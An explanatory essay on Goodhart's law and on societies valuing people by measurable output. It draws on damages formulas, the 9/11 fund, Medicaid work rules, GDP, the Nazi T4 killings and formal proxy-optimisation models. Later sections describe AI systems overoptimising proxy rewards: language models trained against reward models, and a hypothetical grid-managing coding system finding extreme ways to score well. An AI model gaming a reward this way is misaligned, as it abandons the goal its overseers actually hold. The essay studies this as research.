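# Goodhart's law and the measurement of human worth by output

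## What is a proxy, and what does Goodhart's law say about it?

Until a few years ago, a manager who received a clean, well-organised report could assume that its writer had worked carefully on it. Good prose took time, and someone who spent that time had usually thought about the contents as well. The manager therefore took the polish as a sign that the writer was careful and perhaps ready for promotion. A language model can now produce the same polish in seconds for a writer who has thought very little. *Goodhart's Law at Scale*, a short blog digest by Random Chaos, describes this as a break in a correlation that reviewers of office work had long relied on. The report may be no worse than before, but it is no longer evidence about its writer.

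The polish in this example is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they value but find hard to measure. The thing they value, here the writer's care and judgement, is the *target value*. Exam grades are a proxy for understanding, and citation counts are a proxy for a scholar's contribution to a field. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target value when people use it to guide their decisions.

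Proxies differ from their target values for practical reasons. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives two, limited time and limited resources. A journal editor would like to know whether other scientists can replicate a study before accepting it, but nobody knows that yet, so the committees that hire professors on their publication records do not know it either. A test can have only so many questions, and a paper only so many reviewers. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, adds convenience. The physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed the h-index to rank scientists by how often others cite their papers. It was easy to compute from an existing database, and Manheim thinks the available data largely dictated the choice.

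Manheim also points out that the target value may itself be unclear or disputed. People want schools to produce employable adults, curious minds and informed citizens, for example, but these aims sometimes conflict, and no single grade can track all of them. The problem bears directly on measuring people, because human worth is at least as disputed as the purpose of a school.

### Three wordings of the law

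Goodhart's own version came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. The money supply can be measured by several different totals of cash and deposits, and each country chose the one that had kept the steadiest relationship with incomes and prices. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property boom and bust would explain some of that, but Goodhart recalled in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the totals governments had chosen as targets.

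He made the point that year in a paper on British monetary management, presented at a conference in Sydney. The Reserve Bank of Australia lists the paper as the first reference to the law, which holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". Goodhart later called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

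The American psychologist Donald T. Campbell published a similar idea in the same decade, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, think he arguably came first. Campbell wrote that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making ...", and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to ...".

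Campbell's police example illustrates both claims. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. Officers made the rate inaccurate by leaving complaints unrecorded, or by not recording them until they had a culprit. The pressure also distorted justice, because burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The researcher whose work Campbell drew on believed that many of those confessions were false.

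Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People trusted the census more, even though it had very few safeguards and the vote count had elaborate ones. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while almost nothing had depended on the census until recently. He conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities, in which Strathern restated a line that the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin had published a year earlier. Strathern's example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it helps anyone tell one student from another,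 even if no student cheats.

The three sentences are about different things. Goodhart's is about inference. A policymaker acts on a relationship between two quantities and finds that it no longer holds. Campbell's is about what people do to a number, and to their own work, when rewards depend on the number. Strathern's is about the measure alone and doesn't explain how it stops being a good one. Manheim makes much the same distinction between the first two, and so does the blogger alexwlchan in *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, which quotes Cat Hicks's remark that people in the technology industry who cite Goodhart mostly mean Campbell.

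Strathern's version is the most widely used. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a study of the economics of automation, explicitly builds on it rather than on Goodhart's original. Strathern's version is also the least cautious of the three, because it drops the words "tend to". Taken literally, it is too strong. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) defines formal cases in which a proxy stays informative however hard someone optimizes it, as well as cases in which optimizing it drives the goal to its minimum. The claim worth defending is the weaker one, that measures *tend* to drift from their target values when people use them to guide decisions.

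*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues that Goodhart's law applies even where no authority has announced a target, because any proxy that settles a competition becomes a target for the competitors. For example, employees learned to produce polished reports because those got people promoted, though no government had set a target for them.

### What "human worth" can mean

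In the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) called *Of Power, Worth, Dignity, Honour, and Worthiness*, Thomas Hobbes defined a man's worth as his price, "so much as would be given for the use of his power". That price depends on what somebody else needs, so a good general is worth more in war than in peace, and an honest judge is worth more in peace. The buyer sets the price, however highly the seller values himself. Hobbes defined honouring people as showing the value one sets on them, and "dignity" as the value the state sets on them, which it shows through offices and titles.

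On Hobbes's account, everything people call worth is measured on a single scale. Later usage separates three things that he treated as one.

*Market value* is what others will pay for a person's work. Hobbes gave the example of a general, whose price falls when peace comes even though his skill is unchanged, because price depends on the buyer's need. A cheap substitute would also lower the price.

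*Social standing* is the esteem and recognition that others actually give a person. In *Recognition*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Iser (2026) observes that recognising people for some feature means valuing them for it as well as admitting that they have it, and often taking on an obligation to treat them accordingly. Standing does not always match pay, since a lifeboat volunteer may have a great deal of standing and earn nothing, and plenty of well-paid people have little standing.

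*Moral worth* is the claim to respect and protection that a person has simply as a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on respect explains the idea through a distinction that the philosopher Stephen Darwall drew in 1977. Appraisal respect grades people against a standard, so one person can deserve more of it than another and anyone can lose it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to some fact about a person when deciding how to act. If the fact is that someone is a person, there is nothing to grade, and respect is due "regardless of social position, individual characteristics or achievements, or moral merit". Earlier societies took it for granted that some human beings had more moral worth than others, and the entry notes that racism and sexism still rest on that belief.

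Output is good evidence of market value, since buyers mostly pay for output. It is some evidence of standing, at least among people who admire productive work. Moral worth does not depend on output, and a newborn child or a retired surgeon has as much of it as anyone in mid-career. But how well other people respect someone's moral worth can vary with output. A hospital or a government may protect people more readily when it needs their work, and the people it neglects lose something real, though not their moral worth.

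Someone who agrees with Hobbes will reject this last category. A proxy has to stand for something other than itself. If a person's worth just is the price of their work, then the price is not a proxy for worth and cannot diverge from it, so Goodhart's law does not apply, and a worker whom a machine undercuts really is worth less. The complaint that the measure has gone wrong makes sense only if worth is something other than price.

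### Gaming and substitution

*Gaming* occurs when the people being measured raise the proxy without raising the target value. Campbell described a school experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors earned their fees from pupils' gains on a test, and taught the pupils the answers to particular questions on it. Quartz (2026) described employees who ask an advanced AI model what to have for lunch in order to climb their company's internal ranking of AI use. In both cases, the people being measured made the number a false description of what it stood for.

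*Substitution* happens when a machine produces the proxy in place of the people whose worth the proxy was meant to show. Suppose a translation agency judges its translators by the number of accurate pages they deliver in a day. A translator who pads the pages with wide margins is gaming the count. If the agency instead buys a system that delivers accurate pages by itself, the count may be correct and every page may be good, but the agency can no longer use the count to judge any translator's skill or diligence.

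Gaming and substitution can both involve a machine. An analyst who hands in a model's report under their own name is gaming. If the firm notices and replaces the analyst with the model, that is substitution. Substitution depends on the proxy being *automatable*, which means that a machine can produce it at a cost that competes with a person's.

Gaming and substitution call for different remedies. An employer can try to prevent gaming by measuring better, for instance by checking the pages or keeping the exact criteria secret. Such checks catch false numbers, so they may not help with substitution, where the number may well be true.

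The difference between gaming and substitution also affects which wording of the law fits. Strathern's sentence describes substitution badly, because the page count is still a good measure of pages. Campbell's requires some corruption, and substitution need not involve any. Goodhart's original fits best, because the regularity that good pages came from good translators has collapsed. In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, gaming counts as "adversarial Goodhart", where an agent with different aims causes the breakdown. Substitution looks more like their "change in regime", where a relationship that held across the observed range fails outside it. People learned that output revealed skill when only people could produce it. The fit is loose, since this category concerns proxies at extreme values, and a machine can replace a translator while producing ordinary numbers of pages.

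Goodhart's law applies only when a regularity collapses *because* someone put pressure on it. This would be the case if developers built translation systems because agencies pay by the page. If the systems arrive for unrelated reasons, translators face ordinary obsolescence, which may hurt them just as much but is not an instance of Goodhart's law.

### The argument in five steps

The worry that connects all this to human worth runs as follows.

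1. A society judges people by output that it can count.
2. Countable output is what machines learn to produce.
3. Institutions that pursue the output switch from people to machines.
4. People lose the standing, income or care that came with producing it.
5. Lawmakers add rules to protect those people, and the institutions work around the rules.

The list does not include moral worth. On this argument, people will lose things that others give them. Someone who believes that all people have equal moral worth can accept every step of it, and would see the predicted loss as an injustice.

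The argument needs every step to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. For illustration, a reader who gives each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, would give the whole argument about a one in three chance. A person can therefore find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

Each step can also fail separately. Family, faith and citizenship affect how people treat one another, and where these matter more than work, automation may cut people's earnings without much changing their standing among their neighbours. Some output is easy to count but still hard for a machine to produce, or a machine can produce it cheaply only in a laboratory. A firm that could switch to machines may decline to because its customers want a human being, or because the measured output was never its managers' real goal.

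People may also keep the benefits of producing after they stop. Pensioners already keep an income in countries that pay decent pensions. If machines took over the output and everyone kept their income, standing and care, the result would be more like early retirement than ruin. A protective rule may also hold if people would lose more by evading it than by obeying it.

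## In what ways do societies judge people by their output?

The argument's first step is that a society judges people by output it can count. This is easiest to check where an institution uses a formula, because anyone can read the formula and work out what happens to a person whose output falls. American courts, for example, use a formula to calculate damages for a death.

### Damages for a death

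When someone causes a death through negligence, the victim's family can usually sue for its losses, a large part of which is the victim's future pay. An economist projects that pay forward to retirement and subtracts what the victim would have spent on themselves, because the family would never have received that money. The economist then converts the rest to its present value, the lump sum that would produce the same income if invested today.

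Suppose two victims are both 40, each with a spouse, one child and 25 years of work ahead. One takes home $40,000 a year after tax and the other $160,000, and each would have spent a quarter of it on themselves. If pay rises and interest cancel out, the first family has lost 25 × $30,000, or $750,000, and the second has lost 25 × $120,000, or $3 million. Whoever caused the second death must pay four times as much, solely because that victim earned more.

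The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund applied a version of this calculation to 2,880 deaths. Congress created the Fund eleven days after the attacks of 2001, and families who claimed from it gave up their right to sue for damages. *Final Report*, by Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, describes the method. Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the Fund, and his staff usually started from the victim's average income between 1998 and 2001 and projected it forward much as a court would, with a small deduction for the risk of unemployment. They then added $250,000 for every death and $100,000 for the spouse and each dependant, and subtracted life insurance and similar payments. The flat sums narrow the gap between rich and poor. Before subtracting insurance and similar payments, the two families above would receive $1.2 million and $3.45 million, a ratio of less than three to one.

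For homemakers and retired people, who had no pay, the staff estimated what it would cost to replace the cooking, cleaning and child care that the victim had done. For children and students, they generally used the average American wage, which was $32,864 in 2000. They used figures for men's working lives and pay growth for everyone, because women's working lives were shorter on average and would have produced smaller awards.

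Awards for a death ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million, with a median of about $1.7 million. The averages below are the total for each income band divided by the number of claims in that band.

| Victim's yearly income | Deaths | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | $0.8 million |
| Under $25,000 | 163 | $1.1 million |
| $25,000 to $99,999 | 1,591 | $1.5 million |
| $100,000 to $199,999 | 633 | $2.3 million |
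| $200,000 to $499,999 | 310 | $3.4 million |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 89 | $4.7 million |
| $1 million to $1,999,999 | 52 | $5.7 million |
| $2 million to $3,999,999 | 17 | $6.3 million |
| $4 million or more | 8 | $6.4 million |

The average award rises from each band to the next, but much more slowly than income. Victims in the top band earned at least 160 times as much as those who earned under $25,000, and their families received about six times as much.

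It is debatable whether any of this judged the victims' worth. Officially, the formula measured what the survivors had lost, and a family that loses a larger income loses more money. But many families took the sum as a verdict on the person. Feinberg and colleagues describe the complaint of a firefighter's widow who was to receive less than a stockbroker's widow: "Why are you demeaning the value of his life?" In this report's terms, the Fund had estimated her husband's market value, and she took the estimate as a judgment of his moral worth.

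Feinberg came to think that equal sums would probably have been better. Nobody would have had to guess how the victims' careers would have gone, the payments would have gone out faster, and the families might have been less divided. He conceded that the same cheque means something different to a banker's family and a waiter's. Equal payments had a precedent in federal law, which already gave a flat $250,000 to the family of any firefighter or police officer killed on duty. But Sebok (2004), in *The Post-September 11 Compensation of Different Victim Groups*, thought equal payments would probably have made the Fund much less successful. Congress wanted to draw families away from suing the airlines, and a family that could hope for several million dollars in court had little reason to accept a modest flat sum. If Sebok is right, the Fund had to base its payments on earnings partly because the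 courts already based damages on them.

### Benefits that depend on hours of work

In 2018 Arkansas began requiring some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activity. More than 18,000 people lost their coverage within months, and a federal judge stopped the rule in March 2019. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues at Harvard surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three comparison states and found that the uninsured share had risen in the age group the rule covered, while employment had not. More than 95% of the people the rule targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt.

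That last figure suggests that most people who lost coverage lost it over paperwork. The state meant to measure work but could count only reported hours, which were a poor proxy for work among people who had not heard of the rule or could not manage the reporting.

From 1 January 2027, a national rule will require some adults aged 19 to 64 to meet one of several conditions to qualify for Medicaid. They must show 80 hours a month of work, community service or a work programme, study at least half-time, or earn a minimum income. KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law* reports that 44 states, counting Washington, DC, must apply the rule, mainly to adults who gained coverage when states expanded Medicaid. The main exemptions include disabled and medically frail people and the parents of children under 14 (AJMC, 2026).

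States will probably start enforcing the rule at different times. Nebraska has applied it since May 2026. On 13 November CMS, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, allowed states to delay the penalties until 30 June 2027. States that delay will still check whether people meet the rule, but will not refuse or remove anyone solely for failing it. A week later Casolo (2026), in *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement*, named California and Connecticut among four states that planned to delay the penalties.

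For people in paid jobs, the rule's income test measures the market value of their work more than their effort. The threshold is $580 a month, which the health policy organisation CHCS notes is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. Someone earning $29 an hour passes after 20 hours, while someone on the minimum wage has to work all 80.

Forecasters expect many people to lose coverage. KFF's *A Closer Look at the Work Requirement Provisions* reports that the Congressional Budget Office expects work requirements to save more federal money than any other Medicaid provision in the law, and that it earlier estimated they would also add the most people to the uninsured. Georgetown CCF's *Tracking Implementation of H.R. 1 Medicaid Work Reporting Requirements* cites an Urban Institute estimate that 4.9 to 10.1 million people will lose coverage by 2028, though this includes the effect of more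 frequent renewals. *States Need More Time to Prepare for Medicaid Work Requirement*, from the left-leaning think tank CBPP, argues that years of evidence from several programmes show no gain in employment from such rules. Arkansas's results fit that claim, but they come from a single state whose rule lasted less than a year.

Under the national rule, a worker who loses a job to a machine could keep Medicaid by volunteering or studying. The activity need not be paid, but it must be countable, and the worker must be able to prove it.

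### What GDP leaves out

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that a country produces in a given period. It omits most of the work households do for themselves, including cooking, cleaning and looking after children and ageing parents. The economist Arthur Pigou pointed out a century ago that if a man married his housekeeper and stopped paying her, national income would fall, even if she kept doing the same work.

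The omission is large. In 2018 the International Labour Organization estimated that people do 16.4 billion hours of unpaid care work a day, as much as two billion people working eight-hour days. Women do roughly three-quarters of this work. At the minimum wage it would be worth about 9% of world GDP, and at a nurse's or teacher's pay it would be worth much more. Feinberg's staff faced a similar choice of wage when they priced a homemaker's services.

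GDP does not grade individuals and affects them indirectly, so it is weaker evidence for the first step than a damages award. A government that wants GDP to grow has a reason to move a parent into paid work, and GDP does not count the care the parent stops giving as a loss. Several proposed replacements for GDP would.

### Capacity to work and the T4 killings

An extreme case is the Nazi programme "Aktion T4", in which doctors and officials selected patients in psychiatric and care institutions for murder. The registration form for each patient required a detailed description of how productive the patient's labour was. The programme killed more than 70,000 people, according to German History in Documents and Images. Public protests led the regime to halt it officially in August 1941, but the regime resumed the killings more secretly a few months later.

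For decades, historians had to rely mostly on the records of later trials. *Zur bürokratischen Abwicklung eines Massenmords* (Hinz-Wessels, Fuchs and colleagues, 2005) reported that nearly 30,000 of the victims' medical files had since been found in an archive of the East German secret police. Researchers could use the files to examine how much eugenic and economic motives each influenced the selection, and one project set out to analyse 3,000 of the files.

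Work performance was a decisive criterion in selecting patients to be killed. T4-Denkmal's *Exclusion of adults*, a page on the website of the Berlin memorial to the victims, reports that patients who could work productively and independently had the highest survival rates. Those who could do no work, or only simple tasks such as gluing bags, were at particular risk. Most of the victims were women, selected mainly because they had less capacity for the institutions' work than male patients did. Whether a patient's illness was hereditary made no practical difference, although the regime had built its propaganda about such patients on heredity.

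Output was one criterion among several. Bedridden patients and those whom staff described as restless or dangerous also survived less often. A study of 394 patients whom officials sent to their deaths from the Bavarian hospital at Günzburg found that age, diagnosis, length of stay and Jewish origin mattered. Some of these factors overlap with capacity to work, since bedridden patients could not work, and survival rates alone cannot fully separate them. Still, the finding about heredity is hard to explain unless economic usefulness mattered a great deal.

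The patients who could not work were of no use to the people who had power over them, and the regime recognised no other claim they might have had. The case shows how far judging people by output can go, but not how likely other societies are to go that far.

### How an outside score becomes a person's own standard

People can also judge themselves by the standards others apply to them, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls *value capture*. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) defines it as adopting a value from outside without adapting it to one's own situation. It happens when people whose values are rich or still forming live or work among simpler, usually numerical versions of those values, and the simpler versions come to dominate their decisions. Nguyen describes a couple on a long European holiday who refused to go to the opera with their friends because it would not add enough steps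 to their Fitbit counts.

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied a larger example, the law school rankings published by *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, applicants had to work out what they wanted from a legal education, because the schools had different missions. Afterwards, most aimed for the highest-ranked school that would take them. The schools changed too, but they had a clear incentive, because they quickly lost donations and applicants when their rank fell. Some applicants also had an incentive, because employers look at rank. But most seemed to care about rank for its own sake, and Nguyen counts only that kind of caring as value capture.

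A person can use a proxy without being captured by it, for example by counting steps for a few months and stopping if they don't feel any healthier. Nguyen accepts that capture is sometimes worthwhile, since people buy step counters because they want the push. The drawback is a poor fit, because an institution needs a measure that works the same way for everyone and so can't adapt it to a particular person.

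Accounting researchers have found something similar in experiments on managers and call it *surrogation*. For example, a manager whose job is to please customers starts to treat the satisfaction survey as if it were satisfaction. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler found that managers did this even when it worked against the strategy the measure was meant to serve. Paying managers by the measure made surrogation worse, but it persisted when the researchers took the payment away. Later experiments by Tayler and others found surrogation among managers who had only seen a measure and been told that it counted no more towards their pay than any other.

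Choi and colleagues found that pay increased surrogation less when it was based on several measures of a strategy instead of one. They also found less surrogation overall when managers had helped choose the strategy, though just taking part in the discussion did not seem to help as much. Jeremiah Bentley found that managers surrogated less when they could explain their decisions in words.

These studies concern steps, school rankings and business strategy, and none tested whether people come to measure their own *worth* by output. But if people adopt a standard after a few months with a wristband, decades of pay reviews probably have a similar effect. People who judge themselves by their output could then lose self-respect when they lose a job, even if their friends thought no less of them. This may be part of why unemployment hurts so much.

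### Where output does not count

Much of what societies give people does not depend on output. In a democracy, a surgeon and an unemployed labourer have one vote each. Defendants who lose their jobs keep the right to a fair trial, and many constitutions base such rights on the equal dignity of all people. Even the new Medicaid rule exempts people too ill to work.

Children are the largest exception, because they receive years of care and schooling before they produce anything anyone would pay for. Investment in future workers explains some spending on schools, but not why hospitals treat children who will never be well enough to work.

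Pensions are a less clear exception to the idea that societies support only the productive. They continue for decades after a person stops working, but in many countries the amount depends on how long the person worked and how much they earned, so it still depends on past output. A worker who retires at 67 has had a whole career to earn a pension, while someone whose occupation disappears when they are 25 has had only a few years.

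## When does maximising a measure harm the thing it stands for?

Maximising a measure can do harm when people raise it by taking time or money from something it omits. GDP omits most unpaid care, for example, but a country could raise its GDP while parents looked after their children exactly as before. Even when people do make that trade, they may gain more than they lose. A small mathematical model helps to show when the trade leaves them worse off.

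### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) built the model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* to study AI systems that pursue an incomplete goal. It fits a government that maximises GDP equally well, because it does not assume that a machine is pursuing the goal. The model has four parts.

- A *state* of the world is a list of numbers, s = (s₁, …, sₙ). Each number is a *feature*, something that matters to how good the world is, and feature i cannot fall below a minimum, bᵢ.
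- *True utility*, u(s), scores how good a state is. It plays the role of the target value, and it rises with every feature.
- The *proxy*, û(s), depends on only some of the features and rises with each of those. The others are the *unmentioned features*.
- The *cost*, c(s), also rises with every feature. Only states with c(s) ≤ 0 are affordable, which is how the model represents limited resources.

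Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that uses a system to choose which posts to show. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of posts and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of their four values. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of these values can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement, since revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

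Suppose, for illustration, that no feature can fall below zero, and that the site starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6 each for variety and well-being, a total of 18. As the system moves attention towards revenue and engagement, the total rises, reaching a maximum of 20 if all four features meet at 5. But nothing makes the system stop there, and it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the other two, a total of 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own simulation, the site ended up worse off than it started whichever two features the designers chose.

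The total rises and then falls because, in this example, a feature adds less true utility per unit of resources as it grows. They call this rate the feature's *sensitivity*. At the start, attention given to revenue adds twice as much true utility as the same attention given to variety, so the exchange raises the total. Once all four features equal 5, any further exchange lowers it.

### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

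Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process settles at a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its minimum there. This is why variety and well-being fell to zero.

1. Suppose the proxy is as high as possible, but some unmentioned feature k is still above its minimum.
2. Lower sₖ by a small amount ε. The proxy stays the same, because it does not depend on k, and the cost falls, because every feature costs something.
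3. Spend the saving on raising a feature j that the proxy does include, by a small amount δ. If δ is small enough, the new state s′ is still affordable, so c(s′) ≤ 0.
4. The proxy is now higher than before, û(s′) > û(s). But step 1 supposed that it was already as high as possible, so the supposition was false.

The argument applies to every feature the measure leaves out, however much people care about it. The harm can occur even when nobody cheats and all the numbers are accurate, so checks for gaming would not detect it.

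The argument could fail at step 2, which assumes that lowering a feature the proxy omits always frees some resources. If something the proxy includes also produces that feature with no extra resources, lowering the feature frees none, and maximising the proxy need not reduce it.

The theorem describes only where the process ends, not how long it takes, and most institutions stop well short of maximising anything. It also doesn't show that the end result is bad, since an outcome could in principle minimise every feature the measure omits and still be the best one available.

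### Neth's example: the starting point matters

The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines when the end is bad, using an example with two features. Neth calls them happiness and beauty, but x can equally stand for measured output and y for the good things that output omits, such as health and time with family. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can fall below zero, and the affordable states are those with

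2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The best feasible state has x = y ≈ 3.32 and a utility of about 6.64. Someone who maximises only x will push y down to 0. Since 2⁰ = 1, that leaves 19 for 2ˣ, so x and true utility both end at about 4.25.

Suppose a society starts at (3, 3), with a utility of 6. The table shows its path from there to the end, assuming that the society gives up y only when it has to.

| Output x | Omitted goods y | True utility x + y |
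|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first there are spare resources, so output (x) rises without reducing anything else. After that, each step gains less x for each unit of y lost, and the last step gains only 0.08 of x for a whole unit of y. Output still rises at every step, so anyone who watched only x would see steady progress.

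A society that starts at (2, 2), with a utility of 4, also ends with a utility of 4.25. It gains slightly, though it could have gained much more. In this example, maximising output harms a society whose utility starts above 4.25 and benefits one that starts below.

The rise and fall in the table also appears in experiments on AI. Neth points to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which found similar curves when researchers trained language models to score well on a simplified stand-in for the judgement they cared about. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have found the same inverted U with training methods that don't use a separate stand-in model. These results are about language models, and institutions may behave differently.

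### Compactness and two replacements

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had their own account of when the end is bad, based on a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. It requires that for every number r, the set of states that are affordable and have a utility of at least r,

{s : u(s) ≥ r} ∩ {s : c(s) ≤ 0},

is compact. Roughly, a set is compact if it includes its own edge and nobody can travel for ever in any direction without leaving it. So Compactness means that if people change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either unaffordable or bad.

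They proved that Compactness holds exactly when maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility below any given level, provided that a feature the proxy omits can fall far enough. If y could fall to −10 in Neth's example, x would still reach only 4.32, and true utility would end at −5.68.

Neth objects that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because of the proviso. The example satisfies Compactness, yet the society that starts at (2, 2) gains from maximising output, because y cannot fall below zero. It is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a floor. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks the states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, although someone who starts at (3, 3) and maximises x still ends up in a worse state.

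Neth proposes two other conditions. In both, S is the set of states that are affordable and respect the minimums.

*Minimal Balance* holds if every best state keeps at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. In symbols, for every s in S that maximises u, there is an unmentioned feature k with sₖ > bₖ. When this holds, maximising the proxy cannot lead to a best state, because it takes all unmentioned features to their minimum. Neth compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed budget. The proxy is like a deal that some of them make without the others, and a fair deal would hardly leave everyone absent with nothing.

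*Actual Balance* adds the starting state, s⁰. It holds if some feature k that the proxy omits starts above its minimum, bₖ, and every state that minimises k is worse than the start. In symbols, s⁰ₖ > bₖ, and u(s⁰) > u(s) for every s in S with sₖ = bₖ. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would.

Minimal Balance holds from both starting points in the example, because the best state has y ≈ 3.32. Actual Balance holds from (3, 3) but fails from (2, 2). Neth measures the damage with two kinds of *proxy loss*. The ideal loss is the gap in true utility between the best state and the state that maximising the proxy produces, about 2.4 here. It is also the most utility that anyone should give up to discover and pursue true utility instead. The actual loss is the drop in true utility from the starting state to the result, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25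 from (2, 2).

Neth's conditions suit a disputed value such as human worth better than Compactness does, because they require less agreement about numbers. Actual Balance depends only on which states are better than others. Two people could disagree about how much a neighbour's care is worth and still agree that a society without such care would be worse than the present one.

Whether Actual Balance is true of a real society is an empirical question. Neth finds it plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. In Neth's example, an academic department's papers already have some significance, and no number of papers would make up for losing all of that significance. Actual Balance seems right for a country where most people have some health, leisure and company to lose. A country where people have very little of anything may be closer to (2, 2), and could reasonably pursue output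 for a while.

### Measures that omit nothing

The model covers proxies that leave features out. Neth notes that it does not capture measures that include every feature but give some the wrong weight. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) took up this case in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and found conditions under which a proxy that depends on every feature can still lead to catastrophe.

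They also studied proxies that are right about almost every state, using a railway junction as an example. Two trains approach two switches, and an automatic controller decides whether each train goes straight or turns. People value the four possible results at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if only one turns, and 0 if both turn and crash. A proxy could match these values for the first three results but give the crash a value of 1. It would be right in three cases out of four, yet a controller maximising it would choose the crash every time.

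Cross and colleagues proved that if people regard no state as perfect, an error in the value assigned to even one state can cause such a disaster. Most errors would not, because the wrong value has to fall on a terrible state and be higher than the values of all the others.

The harm also depends on how capable the maximiser is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give the example of a coding system that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded based on a count of outages and some periodic tests. An incompetent system would do little harm because engineers would reject its changes, but a very capable one could find extreme ways to score well. Under the conditions they assume, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal of this kind does worse than one that acts at random, while a moderately capable one produces good results. A crude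 measure can therefore work well for years and fail when someone becomes much better at raising the score.

### Rare large errors

In the models so far, the proxy is wrong because of what it includes or how it values a state. A measure can also be wrong at random, as when an applicant has a lucky day in a test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied this case with a single equation,

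M = G + ξ,

where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. They asked what happens to people who keep only the options with the highest M.

Under the weak version of Goodhart's law, the measure M stops being informative about the goal G among the top options, so selecting more strictly is useless. Under the strong version, M and G become negatively correlated among the top options, so selecting more strictly does harm. Which version applies depends mainly on how common very large errors in M are.

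If the goal and the errors both follow a bell curve, very large errors almost never happen. The correlation between the measure and the goal among the top options fades to zero, but extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* calls this case "benign" because the goal keeps rising as people select more strictly, provided the goal varies more than the error.

Power-law errors are different, because most are small but a few are enormous. Suppose applicants' ability lies between 0 and 1, the density of errors is proportional to 1/x⁵, and an employer considers only applicants who score above 10. Applicants with an ability of 1 need an error above 9. Errors that large average 12, so these applicants score 13 on average. Applicants with an ability of 0 need an error above 10. Those errors average 13.3, so the least able applicants who get through have the highest scores on average.

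If the employer keeps raising the pass mark, ability matters less and less to who passes. The average ability of those who pass eventually falls back to the average of everyone who applied, so the test is no better or worse than picking at random. The results can be much worse if the worst options have the largest errors, for example if the people who know least cheat most on the test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case of this kind in which the goal falls without limit.

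They also offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors such as these. If the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, it can be counterproductive to select a smaller fraction than

α = √(1/ρ² − 1).

With a correlation of 0.9, the smallest share of candidates an employer can safely select is about half, and with 0.99 it is 14%. Selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995, and no real test of applicants comes close. If the errors follow a bell curve, the employer can be far more selective. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximation, a correlation of 0.99 would then allow an employer to select about one candidate in 50 billion.

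Many everyday measures are safer than the rule suggests. An exam marked out of 100 cannot be wrong by more than 100 marks, whereas a count of citations or views has no upper limit. The thickness of the tail, meaning how common enormous errors are, is also an imperfect guide to the harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* describes a case where large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal, and the goal falls faster when enormous errors are rarer.

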